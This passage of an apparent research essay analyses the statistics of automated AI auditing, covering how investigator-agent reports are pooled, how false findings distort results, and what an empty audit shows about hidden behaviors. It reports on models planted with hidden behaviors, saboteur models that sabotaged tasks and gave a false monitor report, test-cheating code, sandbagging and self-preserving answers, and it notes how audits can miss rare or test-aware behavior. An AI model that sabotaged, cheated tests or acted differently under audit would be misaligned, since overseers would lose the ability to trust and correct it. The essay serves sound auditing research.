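Anthropic's investigator agent solved the auditing game in 13% of single runs, and in 42% of attempts when another agent combined the findings of many runs. Wyatt Boyer, who summarized the Anthropic study for a reading group in October 2025, says the combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. The comparison below depends on this secondhand figure of ten.

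If the ten runs were independent, at least one report would contain the answer 75% of the time, so an agent that always recognized a correct report would have solved the game far more often than 42% of the time.

Much of the gap may come from cases where only one of the ten reports was correct. This would happen 37% of the time, and two or more reports would be correct 38% of the time. An agent that trusted only explanations given by at least two reports would therefore succeed 38% of the time, which is close to the actual result. The match may be a coincidence, but a single correct report is easy to dismiss when the other nine are confident and wrong.

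The runs' failures may also have been correlated, or the pooled reports may have come from slightly weaker runs. *When AI Snitches*, an account of the study by the software vendor Maxim AI, gives the single-run success rate as 10% to 13%. At 10%, at least one of ten independent reports would contain the answer 65% of the time. But the combining agent may have solved some games by investigating further or by joining partial clues from several reports, in which case it recognized correct reports even less often than the 42% suggests.

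These agents date from July 2025. Newer models do better on many tasks but still leave out things they have found. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a benchmark in which agents study the records of a wiki that a swarm of AI agents had used as a message board. Each agent writes a report of up to 3,000 words, and a grader compares it with 38 findings by human investigators. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, but when the researchers asked it for a 5,000-word report, it covered 6 percentage points more of the findings. No other model they tested this way gained more than 3 points. The benchmark's agents worked from fixed records and had no target model to question, so their scores can't replace the 42%.

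OpenAI's models were also less likely than other models to attribute the swarm to an AI company, even after the researchers altered the records to point to Anthropic. If an auditor uses the same model to do the runs and to combine their reports, the same blind spot can affect both stages.

### A thousand suspicions

Each run in AuditBench can produce up to ten guesses, so 100 runs can produce 1,000. If 13% of runs succeed and each successful run names the behavior once, about 13 of these guesses are right. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each guess needs about 83 hours to check them all. If the reviewer checks them in random order and always recognizes the right answer, finding the first correct guess takes about 72 checks on average, or six hours.

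Most checkers make mistakes, and when nearly all the guesses are wrong, even a low error rate matters. Let g be the share of guesses that are right, t the chance that the checker accepts a right guess, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted guesses that are right is

gt / (gt + (1 - g)f)

With g = 1.3%, t = 90% and f = 5%, the checker accepts about 12 right guesses and 49 wrong ones, so only 19% of the accepted guesses are right. For half of them to be right, f would have to fall to 1.2%. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share from 19% to 81% if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, but it would add nothing if both checkers made the same mistakes.

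In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) count checking among the resources needed to run an agent and derive how an imperfect checker affects both the number of retries and the share of accepted answers that are wrong. More runs of the same kind do not reduce that share, because they add right and wrong guesses in the same proportion.

Some guesses that count as wrong in AuditBench may describe real flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their base model already had, so an agent can correctly report a problem that nobody planted. Such a report would be useful in a real audit.

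Checking a specific suspicion is usually easier than thinking of it. Anthropic also built an evaluation agent, which takes a description of a behavior and designs a test of how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with a planted behavior from models without it. An auditor could use such an agent to check reports. But the researchers gave it descriptions of behaviors they had planted, so the 88% doesn't measure how often the agent would confirm a false suspicion. Its failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviors, which investigator agents probably find hard too.

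### Counting votes

Another way to sort the reports is to count how many runs suspect the same thing. This works if the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose each run gives one answer, which is right 13% of the time. The table shows how often the right answer gets more votes than the most common wrong one.

| Share of runs that give the most common wrong answer | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
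| 5% | 58% | 96% |
| 20% | 25% | 9% |

If the runs share a fixation, as in the second row, adding runs makes the vote less reliable, because the answer that runs tend to give most often becomes more likely to win even though it is wrong.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found a similar limit when models made many attempts at mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt eventually exceeded 95%. But the success rates of majority voting and reward-model selection leveled off at about 100 attempts, because these methods often failed to pick out a rare correct answer.

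Audit reports are harder to count than answers to mathematics problems because two agents can describe the same behavior in different words. If the auditor groups the reports too finely, votes for one behavior are divided between "favors Russia" and "gives slanted advice on foreign policy". If the groups are too broad, a model's tendency to become peppier as a conversation goes on may be counted as "sycophancy", a mistake agents made in AuditBench.

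Votes are more useful for deciding what to check first. In the example with the 20% fixation, a reviewer who starts with the most common answer will reject it and move on to the next, which will often be the right one. The fixation then adds one check instead of making the whole audit fail. But suspicions that appear in only one run still come last, so this method helps little when p is very low.

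### How existing audits filter their results

For its audit of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic built a breadth-first agent that runs many short investigations of different situations instead of one long one. In tests, it found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. According to Boyer's summary of the study, the agent made two attempts at each of 255 seed instructions, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning of the 510 conversations. The researchers graded the agent by the share of conversations that showed the behavior. The 7 out of 10 therefore measures whether the transcripts contained the evidence, and a human still had to read the transcripts to find it. The researchers had planted the behaviors through the target's instructions, and the agent sometimes used those instructions to uncover them.

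AuditBench's Petri setting uses a similar filter. Petri produced about 318 conversations with each target, another model scored them for how concerning and bizarre they were, and the investigator agent received the top 50. Such a filter favors dramatic behavior over subtle bias. If three of the 318 conversations showed the hidden behavior but scored no higher than average, the top 50 would include at least one of them only 40% of the time.

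A tool can also fill the reports with false leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered targets toward honesty, the targets often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agents investigated those confessions. On models trained first on documents and then, through supervised fine-tuning, to conceal their behavior, steering lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points compared with ordinary chat, and the Petri summaries lowered it by 5 points.

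Agents sometimes receive the right evidence but fail to use it. One AuditBench target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder showed agents that the target was representing the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

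In the January 2026 audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the automated auditor's overall report exposed only one of the three saboteur models, and a human reviewer found the other two. The reviewer was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic, and gave each of the two benign models less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur.

The automated auditor almost always flagged those two models' sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but left it out when it combined its results into an overall report. The two models' average scores didn't stand out either, because even the benign models misbehaved erratically in many transcripts. The human reviewer instead read the transcripts with the highest scores, and many of the incriminating ones had high scores for bizarre behavior.

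Averages can hide rare sabotage. If 21 of 2,100 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2, the 21 raise the overall average by only 0.08 points. A reviewer who reads 50 transcripts at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them, but a reviewer who starts with the highest scores sees them almost immediately.

Reading the worst transcripts can mislead a reviewer, because a large enough batch will contain something alarming even if the model is benign. If one benign transcript in 1,000 looks like sabotage, a batch of 2,100 has an 88% chance of including at least one. In the actual audit, one benign model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The reviewer looked for more examples of clear sabotage, found none, and did not flag the model. Comparing the targets with a well-behaved model also helps. Treutlein and colleagues note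 that the saboteurs' average scores would have been enough to identify them if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models.

The audit was a fairly easy test, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Two benign models are also too few to measure the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who wrongly accuses half of all benign models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

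### How checking costs change the search

Search theorists call a signal from something other than the object they are looking for a false contact. Dobbie (1974), in *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts*, distinguishes false contacts caused by real objects, such as wrecks and whales, from those caused by random noise in the equipment. A searcher who investigates a wreck can mark it with a buoy and ignore it from then on. An auditor can likewise keep a list of rejected suspicions and ignore a harmless quirk when it turns up in later runs. The list is less useful against noise, which can produce a new false suspicion in every run.

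Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2008), in *Optimal discrete search with imperfect specificity*, extended Blackwell's rule to searches with false contacts. In their example, a sensor searches a city for a hostage, one block at a time, and a ground team investigates each detection. As before, qᵢ is the probability that the hostage is in block i, aᵢ the chance of detection there and cᵢ the cost of one search. If the hostage is elsewhere, the sensor gives a false alarm with probability fᵢ, and the team then spends Kᵢ clearing the block. To minimize the expected time, the searcher should always look next where

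qᵢaᵢ / (cᵢ + fᵢKᵢ)

is highest. The only change to Blackwell's rule is that the cost of a search now includes the expected cost of a false alarm.

The tokens used to check false alarms can change the order in which an audit should run its searches. In the earlier example with three suspicions, each run used 50,000 tokens, and the first run looked for political bias because its chance of success was 0.12, compared with 0.10 for flattery. Suppose a check also uses 50,000 tokens, and a run gives a false alarm half the time for bias but only a tenth of the time for flattery. Including checks of false alarms, a run then uses an average of 75,000 tokens for bias and 55,000 for flattery. The chance of success per 50,000 tokens is 0.08 for bias and 0.09 for flattery, so flattery should come first.

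Kress and colleagues show that if checking takes far more resources than searching, the searcher should rank the blocks by qᵢaᵢ/fᵢ, which also maximizes the chance that the first alarm is a true one. This would suit an audit in which runs take few resources and expert reviewers are scarce. The rule is only approximate for audits, because in the model the ground team never makes a mistake and clears the whole block after a false alarm. In an audit, rejecting one report of political bias doesn't rule out other kinds of political bias.

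An auditor must also decide how many guesses to check from each run. Suppose a run uses 50,000 tokens, succeeds 13% of the time and ends with ten guesses ranked by confidence. When the run succeeds, the right guess is ranked first 50% of the time and in the top three 80% of the time. Each check uses 10,000 tokens and is always accurate. The table shows what an auditor can achieve with 1.2 million tokens.

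| Guesses to check per run | Tokens per run, with checks | Number of runs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 20 | 74% |
| 3 | 80,000 | 15 | 81% |
| 10 | 150,000 | 8 | 67% |

Checking three guesses per run is best because it leaves enough money for seven more runs than checking all ten does, even though it discards a fifth of the correct answers. If the guesses were in random order, checking one per run would succeed only 23% of the time, and checking all ten would be the best of the three plans.

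Without a fixed budget, false findings limit how many runs are worth making. Let V be the value of finding the behavior, multiplied by the probability that it exists. Let c be the cost of a run, f the chance that it produces a false finding, and K the cost of dealing with one. After n runs, another is worthwhile only if

Vp(1 - p)^n > c + fK

The left side shrinks with every run, while the right side stays the same. If V is 200 times the cost of a run and p is 13%, an auditor who never gets false findings should make 24 runs. If 5% of runs produce a false finding that costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs falls to 11. If 25% of runs produce one, no run is worth making. Marking rejected suspicions lowers K when they recur, which makes more runs worthwhile.

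In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same effect in programming. Models wrote programs until one passed a limited set of tests, and a fuller set then showed whether it was correct. A correct program earned one point, and an incorrect one that had passed the limited tests lost between zero and eight. Additional attempts carried no penalty, but when errors were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. An auditor should be similarly wary of a suspicion that passes a weak check only after many runs have failed. Unlike these models, the auditor doesn't have to stop at the first suspicion that passes.

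### Sharing findings before the end

Runs could also share findings while still searching. This saves the most effort when one agent can build on another's clue. In the earlier example of an agent that had to find a clue and then work out its meaning, four separate runs succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 91% for one run four times as long. If the four agents shared every clue immediately and with no extra work, they would match the long run's 91% and finish in a quarter of the time.

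Sharing clues can still be worthwhile when some are false. Suppose 30% of first clues are false and mislead every agent that follows them. The four agents then succeed 64% of the time if they share clues and 56% if they work separately.

The result reverses when the hard part is choosing a direction. Suppose 30% of possible directions are productive, and a run in a productive direction succeeds half the time. If ten runs choose their directions independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 80%. If all ten follow the first agent's direction, the chance is only 30%, because they almost always all fail when that agent has chosen badly. If they split into two groups of five that share only within the group, the chance is 50%.

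AI research agents have converged in this way. Claw Times, a news site, reports on an Anthropic experiment in which agents worked in parallel on an alignment research problem. Without assigned directions, they quickly settled on one family of methods and stopped exploring. A team whose agents received different directions kept exploring and did substantially better. Copies of one model may converge even if they never communicate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the convergence came from sharing.

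Anthropic's combining agent falls between the two approaches. The first agents work separately, so none can mislead another, and the combining agent then starts from their findings. An auditor could also let agents share tool instructions and raw transcripts during a run but have them keep their theories to themselves until the end. But agents can still converge on the same idea if they all read the same few transcripts.

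Sharing a list of rejected suspicions across runs avoids repeated checks, but one wrong entry can hide the behavior from every later run. If a check wrongly rejects a true suspicion 10% of the time and the rejection is permanent, the audit can never have more than a 90% chance of success. Requiring two independent rejections raises that limit to 99%, but every suspicion that fails the first check then needs a second.

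## What does an audit that finds nothing show?

Suppose an auditor makes 50 runs, checks every suspicion and confirms none. If each run has a probability p of producing a confirmed finding, the probability that none of the 50 does is (1 - p)^50. This is 5% when p is 5.8%, and lower when p is higher, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 6%.

For n empty runs, the 95% bound is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about -3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 empty runs.

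The bound applies to how often the procedure would find a hidden behavior, not to whether one exists. If p is near zero, the model may have no hidden behavior, or it may have one that these runs almost never find. If one run in 10,000 would find it, 50 runs come up empty 99.5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalizes this limit. When the true rate of harm is below a certain minimum, a clean result from a limited number of roughly independent trials can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The rate depends on what counts as harm, so a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers can raise it above the minimum.

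The rule of three also assumes independent runs. If 50 runs share five prompts and the prompt alone determines the outcome, the auditor has only five independent observations, and the bound is 45% instead of 6%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, measured an error rate of zero, for which the rule of three gave an upper bound of about 2.1%. The researchers did not present this as a bound on the real error rate, because their data contained clusters of results from the same cases.

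Even a large clean audit is weak evidence about rare events in a widely used model. If 2,100 transcripts, the number in Treutlein and colleagues' test, were all clean and independent, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 0.14% per transcript. A million similar conversations with users could still contain up to about 1,400 incidents. If the three attempts at each situation always had the same outcome, that limit would rise to about 4,300 incidents. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that well-trained models may produce unsafe outputs at rates as low as one in a million, which small samples almost never contain.

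### Updating the probability of a hidden behavior

To estimate how likely a hidden behavior is after an empty audit, the auditor also needs a prior probability. Suppose it is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a model without a hidden behavior never produces a confirmed finding. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds after the audit = odds before × M(n)

where M(n) is the probability that all n runs miss the behavior if it exists. With p = 0.13 and 16 runs, M(n) is 0.87^16 = 0.108. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.027, which is a probability of 2.6%.

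If this kind of run can't detect some share u of the possible behaviors, then

M(n) = u + (1 - u)(1 - p)^n

When u is 40%, M(16) is 0.46 and the probability falls only to about 10%. The table shows the effect of further empty runs. In the last column, p follows the beta distribution with a mean of 13% and a correlation of 0.3 between runs.

| Empty runs | Every behavior has p = 13% | 40% undetectable, the rest have p = 13% | p varies around an average of 13% |
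|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 9.1% | 5.5% |

Adding more identical runs barely changes the third column because M(n) can't fall below u. An empty audit can therefore divide the odds by at most 1/u, or 2.5 in this example. To lower the probability from 20% to 1%, the auditor would need a kind of run that, with enough repeats, misses fewer than 4% of possible behaviors.

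A different kind of run would help more than repeating the same kind. Suppose a second kind can find half of the behaviors that the first can't, also with p = 13%, but none that the first can. After 16 empty runs of the first kind, 16 empty runs of the second would lower the probability from 10.4% to 6.7%, while another 16 of the first would lower it only to 9.2%.

Mistakes in checking also weaken the evidence. If all behaviors are detectable but reviewers wrongly dismiss half of the correct reports, the effective p is 6.5%, and the probability of a hidden behavior after 16 empty runs is 7.9% rather than 2.6%.

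Empty runs give no information about u. The main way to estimate it is to audit models with planted behaviors and count the behaviors that no run finds. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which auditors who saw only the models' replies could not identify the models that deliberately performed below their ability. An empty audit with only that access would be weak evidence that a model is not doing this.

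Such estimates are rough because benchmarks contain few behaviors. If a kind of run never found four of AuditBench's 14 behaviors, the 95% confidence interval for u would be 8% to 58%. A long audit that found nothing would then lower a 20% prior to between 2% and 13%. Even if the runs found all 14, u could be as high as 19%. These calculations also assume that the planted behaviors are a random sample of the flaws a real model might have, and nobody knows how accurate that assumption is.

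### Estimating what remains from what turned up once

Many audits find minor quirks but no serious flaw. How often each quirk recurs is evidence of how many others remain undiscovered. Suppose each of an audit's 20 runs ends with one confirmed quirk. The quirk is flattery in ten runs, self-promotion in four and excessive hedging in two. Each of the other four runs ends with a quirk found in no other run.

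The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will report a new quirk is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of quirks that turned up exactly once. Here it is 4/20, or 20%.

This works because each of the 20 runs can be treated as if it came after the other 19. Four of them found something that the other 19 did not. On average, the estimate is exactly right for a run that follows 19 others, so it is slightly too high for the 21st run. If all 20 runs had found nothing, the estimate would be zero, and the rule of three would be a safer guide.

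The statistician Anne Chao used the same kind of counts to estimate how many quirks remain. If each run reports a certain quirk with probability q, the chances that n runs report it never, once and twice are

(1 - q)^n, nq(1 - q)^(n-1) and n(n - 1)/2 × q²(1 - q)^(n-2)

The square of the chance of one report equals the product of the other two chances, multiplied by 2n/(n - 1). If all quirks are equally common, the expected numbers of quirks with zero, one and two reports have the same relationship. If some are rarer than others, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the number with no reports must be at least as large. Chao's lower bound is therefore

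f₀ ≥ (n - 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂)

where f₀ is the number of quirks that no run reported and f₂ the number that exactly two runs reported. In the example, f₂ is 1 and the bound is 0.95 × 16/2 = 7.6. The audit found seven quirks, so these runs could eventually find about 15 or more.

Neither estimator covers behaviors that the runs can't detect, because those never contribute to f₁ or f₂. The estimates can also be imprecise in small audits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With 95% confidence, the Good-Turing estimate is within

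1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/n)

of the true value. For 50 runs this is 74 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 2,600 runs. The typical error is smaller, but the guarantee is of little use to an auditor with a few dozen runs.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how the auditor groups the findings. Treating the four unusual quirks as one category, "odd tone", lowers it from 20% to zero. Splitting the ten reports of flattery into ten kinds, such as flattery about poems or about code, raises it from 20% to 70%.

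In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured a related quantity, the total probability of situations that appear fewer than a chosen number of times in a dataset. In data from wearable sensors and from 275 hospital admissions, about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples. The method assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution, and the result depends heavily on how the data is divided into situations. When they divided another set of sensor data into 78 situations instead of 14, the share with too few examples rose.

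An auditor could use such a threshold to look for situations that need more runs. At p = 13%, five runs in the right situation still miss the behavior half the time. But Pal and colleagues calculated their results from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to anything that never appeared. Their 95% therefore applies to rarely observed situations but not to unseen ones.

False findings can make an audit seem to have missed more than it did. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude scan ten small programs for security flaws, running each scan five times. They compared the reports with those of a conventional scanner made by their own company, Snyk. Of the 161 different reports that only the models made, 80 appeared in just one of the five scans and 24 in exactly two. By the Good-Turing argument, a sixth round of scans would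 add at most about 16 new reports. Chao's bound implies that at least 107 more reports, true or false, were still to come.

Many of those reports may be wrong, however. The reports that matched the scanner's findings were much more stable, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five scans. But repetition doesn't prove that a report is right. In one program, all 25 scans reported a database flaw in code that never used a database. In another, all 25 reported a database flaw that was probably real but that the scanner had missed. An auditor should therefore check findings before counting them, because otherwise the estimate of what remains to be found will include false findings.

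### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use these estimators to work out how many species live in a forest from the ones they trap. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied them to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically feeding it enormous numbers of random inputs. In one example, each path that an input takes through the code counts as a species, including paths that end in a crash.

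The fuzzer tested an image library for 12 hours with 63.6 million inputs and caused no crashes. But 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. Any crash would count as a new path, so the chance of a crash on the next input could be no higher. The rule of three gives a much tighter 95% bound on that chance, about 5 in 100 million. The count of paths seen once is more useful for deciding when to stop. Twelve hours later, the expected wait for a new path had risen from 1.5 to 15 minutes.

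An auditor could similarly treat each type of response from the target model as a species, even if none of them was a flaw. A falling rate of new types would suggest that the runs were exploring little new behavior.

These estimates work best if the chance of finding each species stays constant during the search. Böhme's fuzzer changed its behavior as it ran by reusing inputs that had led to new paths. After 12 hours, Chao's formula implied a total of about 6,400 paths. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The formula is meant to give a lower bound, but the early estimate was too high, perhaps because the fuzzer was still adapting. Investigator agents that share findings during an audit would also change their chances of finding each behavior.

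Böhme stresses that the estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Likewise, an audit's estimates apply only to behaviors that its tools and prompts can elicit. The fuzzing estimates are also hard to check on real software, because nobody can determine from a real program's code alone which parts are reachable, as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) notes.

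A developer cares more about how many users will encounter a defect than about how many fuzzer inputs will trigger it. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good-Turing estimator to users' encounters with defects during a beta test. It estimates the chance that the next user will encounter an undiscovered defect as the share of all encounters that involve a defect that only one user encountered.

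This estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but individual estimates were at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time. With 100 encounters, that rose to 89%. All the tests used synthetic data.

The method also requires a record of how many users encountered each defect. Public bug lists don't provide this, because they usually contain only one report per defect, however many users encounter it. Audit runs don't provide it either, because investigator agents question a model in ways ordinary users rarely do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas add that the estimate applies only to the current version of the software. After a developer retrains a model to remove a flaw, the old counts may not apply to the retrained model.

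### Comparing two audit teams

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. Biologists mark the frogs they catch in a pond, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Software engineers have used the method since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same document.

Suppose team A confirms 12 flaws in a model and team B confirms 10, of which six are the same. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If those are typical, team B found half of all the flaws, so there are about 20. For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's formula,

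N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) - 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each team and m the number found by both. It gives 19.4. The teams have found 16 different flaws, so three or four remain.

The estimate fails if the teams have the same blind spots. If the model had 20 more flaws that neither team could find, the three counts and the estimate would not change. The estimate is also too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 40 flaws, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each of the 20 easier ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 harder ones. On average, each team finds 14 flaws and 7.4 are found by both, which gives an estimate of about 26.

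If the teams have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high. If team A finds each flaw in the first half of the flaws 60% of the time and each flaw in the second half 10% of the time, and team B does the reverse, they still find 14 flaws each, but the overlap shrinks to 2.4 and the estimate rises to about 82. Complementary teams find more flaws together, but comparing their results gives a worse estimate of what remains.

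False findings inflate the estimate too. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in reading an animal's genes create "ghost" individuals that nobody catches again. If each audit team in the first example also reported five nonexistent flaws, the estimate would rise from 19 to 40.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture-recapture on recorded sessions of AI agents where the true number of actions was known. The system's logs lost entries during outages, and Theodoro estimated the total from the overlap between logs. When two logs were interrupted by the same outage, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, the system's final state, raised this to 269. Another 23 planned runs were left out because of technical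 problems.

Nothing in the failed estimates showed that they were wrong. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals that contained the true number fell to about 19%, but the intervals barely widened. An auditor therefore has to examine the teams' methods, not the estimate, to judge whether the teams could share a blind spot.

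Matching findings is also difficult. When Theodoro matched log entries by what the actions did, only 40% of the intervals in one environment contained the true number, compared with 95% when every action had an exact identifier. Hidden behaviors have no identifiers, so audit teams would face the same problem.

### Forecasting behavior that has not appeared

An auditor who already suspects a particular behavior can learn more from each test than whether the behavior appeared. A prompt that fails to elicit the behavior may still have a small chance of eliciting it, called its elicitation probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the largest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the largest probability among many more queries.

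If the behavior is a specific piece of text, the researchers can calculate the probability that a query elicits it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, without waiting for the text to appear. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, -ln(-ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 10,000, or one in a million, should reach.

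The straight line means that -ln p for the most dangerous query falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a probability of 10^-8 and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have a probability of 10^-4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400.

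Extreme value theory partly justifies this linear fit, because the upper tails of many distributions come to follow such a line. But the fit uses only ten points, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can make a model seem safer than it is.

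The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Across all questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when an auditor would most need a forecast.

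Forecasting takes much more computation when the behavior can appear in many wordings, because the auditor has to sample many responses to each query. In a smaller experiment of this kind, the researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, and up to 500 for some substances. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

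The method can show how a suspected hidden behavior, such as loyalty to Russia, might emerge over a million conversations, but it can't reveal one that nobody has thought to test for. It also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ, as they would if attackers adapted their requests to the model or users put it to new purposes. The forecasts would also be too low if the model behaved better when it recognized a test, because its elicitation probabilities would be lower during the audit than in use.

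## How should the budget be moved as results come in?

Koopman's division of effort requires the auditor to know how well each kind of run works. Nobody knows this for a new target model, so the auditor has to use part of the search budget to find out. An even split wastes runs on poor tools, but an auditor who commits early to the tool that seems best may abandon a better one after two unlucky runs.

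### Why ordinary bandit rules reward repeats

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. One standard rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), takes each machine's average payout, adds a margin that shrinks as the gambler plays that machine more, and picks the machine with the highest total. Another, Thompson sampling, draws a random success rate for each machine from those that are plausible given the results so far, and picks the machine with the highest draw. Under both rules, the gambler keeps trying poorly known machines for a while and gradually settles on the best one.

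These rules work well when every success counts. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service scenarios and weighted each failure from 1 to 5 by how much harm it could do. With 50 trials, a version of Thompson sampling collected 86% of the highest possible weighted total, compared with 25% for an even split. At 700 trials the even split reached 81%, because by then it had used most of the recorded trials.

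But the total counts the same scenario again each time it fails. An auditor who has confirmed that a model flatters its users gains little from ten more confirmations. A simple remedy, described in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), is to block each combination of instructions once it has made the target misbehave, so that the program has to try others. Different combinations can still expose the same flaw.

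### Good-UCB

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) presents a rule that counts only new finds. Its example is an electricity grid whose operators have a few minutes to identify as many dangerous faults as possible among more than 100,000 candidates. Several sources can suggest faults to simulate, and simulating the same fault twice is useless. In an audit, the sources would be kinds of run and the faults would be flaws in the target model.

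The rule, called Good-UCB, works as follows:

1. Draw once from every source.
2. For each source, count the flaws that it has produced exactly once and that no other source has produced. Divide this count, f₁, by the number of draws from that source, n. This is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that its next draw will reveal something new.
3. Add a margin for uncertainty, which gives the score f₁/n + C√(ln(4t)/n), where t is the number of the coming draw and C sets the size of the margin.
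4. Draw from the source with the highest score, update the counts and repeat.

The table shows a hypothetical audit after 24 runs, with C = 0.5. The last column uses the same margin but replaces f₁/n with the share of runs that found any flaw, as an ordinary bandit rule would.

| Tool | Runs | Runs that found a flaw | Flaws seen exactly once | Good-UCB score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
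| Chat | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| Text completion | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation reader | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The ordinary rule picks chat, which found flattery in eight of its ten runs. Good-UCB picks text completion, whose four successes each found a different flaw. If the next text completion run repeats one of those flaws, text completion's score drops to 0.60. Good-UCB also ranks the activation reader above chat, because four runs are too few to dismiss it.

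Bubeck and colleagues compared Good-UCB with an even split in a simulation with seven sources. Items of interest made up 51.2% of the first source, and this share halved with each source, down to 0.8% in the seventh. Their formulas for very large sources imply that an even split needs about 2.3 times as many draws as Good-UCB to reduce the undiscovered items to no more than 1.6% of every source. In that limit, Good-UCB divides its draws in the same way as Koopman's formula, although it isn't given the rates in advance.

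Mistakes also matter less than in an ordinary bandit problem, where a gambler never recovers the winnings lost on a bad machine. An auditor who picks the wrong tool can still find the missed flaws later with the better one, so the shortfall eventually shrinks to zero if the search continues. With a small budget it may not shrink in time, and the mathematical guarantee is too loose to help much. For five sources and 100 draws, its upper limit on the shortfall is more than 800 finds.

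### Where the assumptions fail in an audit

Good-UCB assumes each source produces independent draws from a fixed distribution. Fresh runs roughly meet this assumption, unless agents share their findings or the developer retrains the target during the audit.

The proofs also assume that no two sources can produce the same item of interest. This is false for investigator agents, since chat and text completion can both reveal flattery. Bubeck and colleagues give an example of the problem this can cause. Source 1 always produces item A, source 2 produces A or B with probability 0.4 each, and source 3 produces A or C with probability 0.4 each. With two draws, a searcher who always takes the best next draw starts with source 1 and finds 1.4 distinct items on average, while drawing once from each of sources 2 and 3 finds 1.44.

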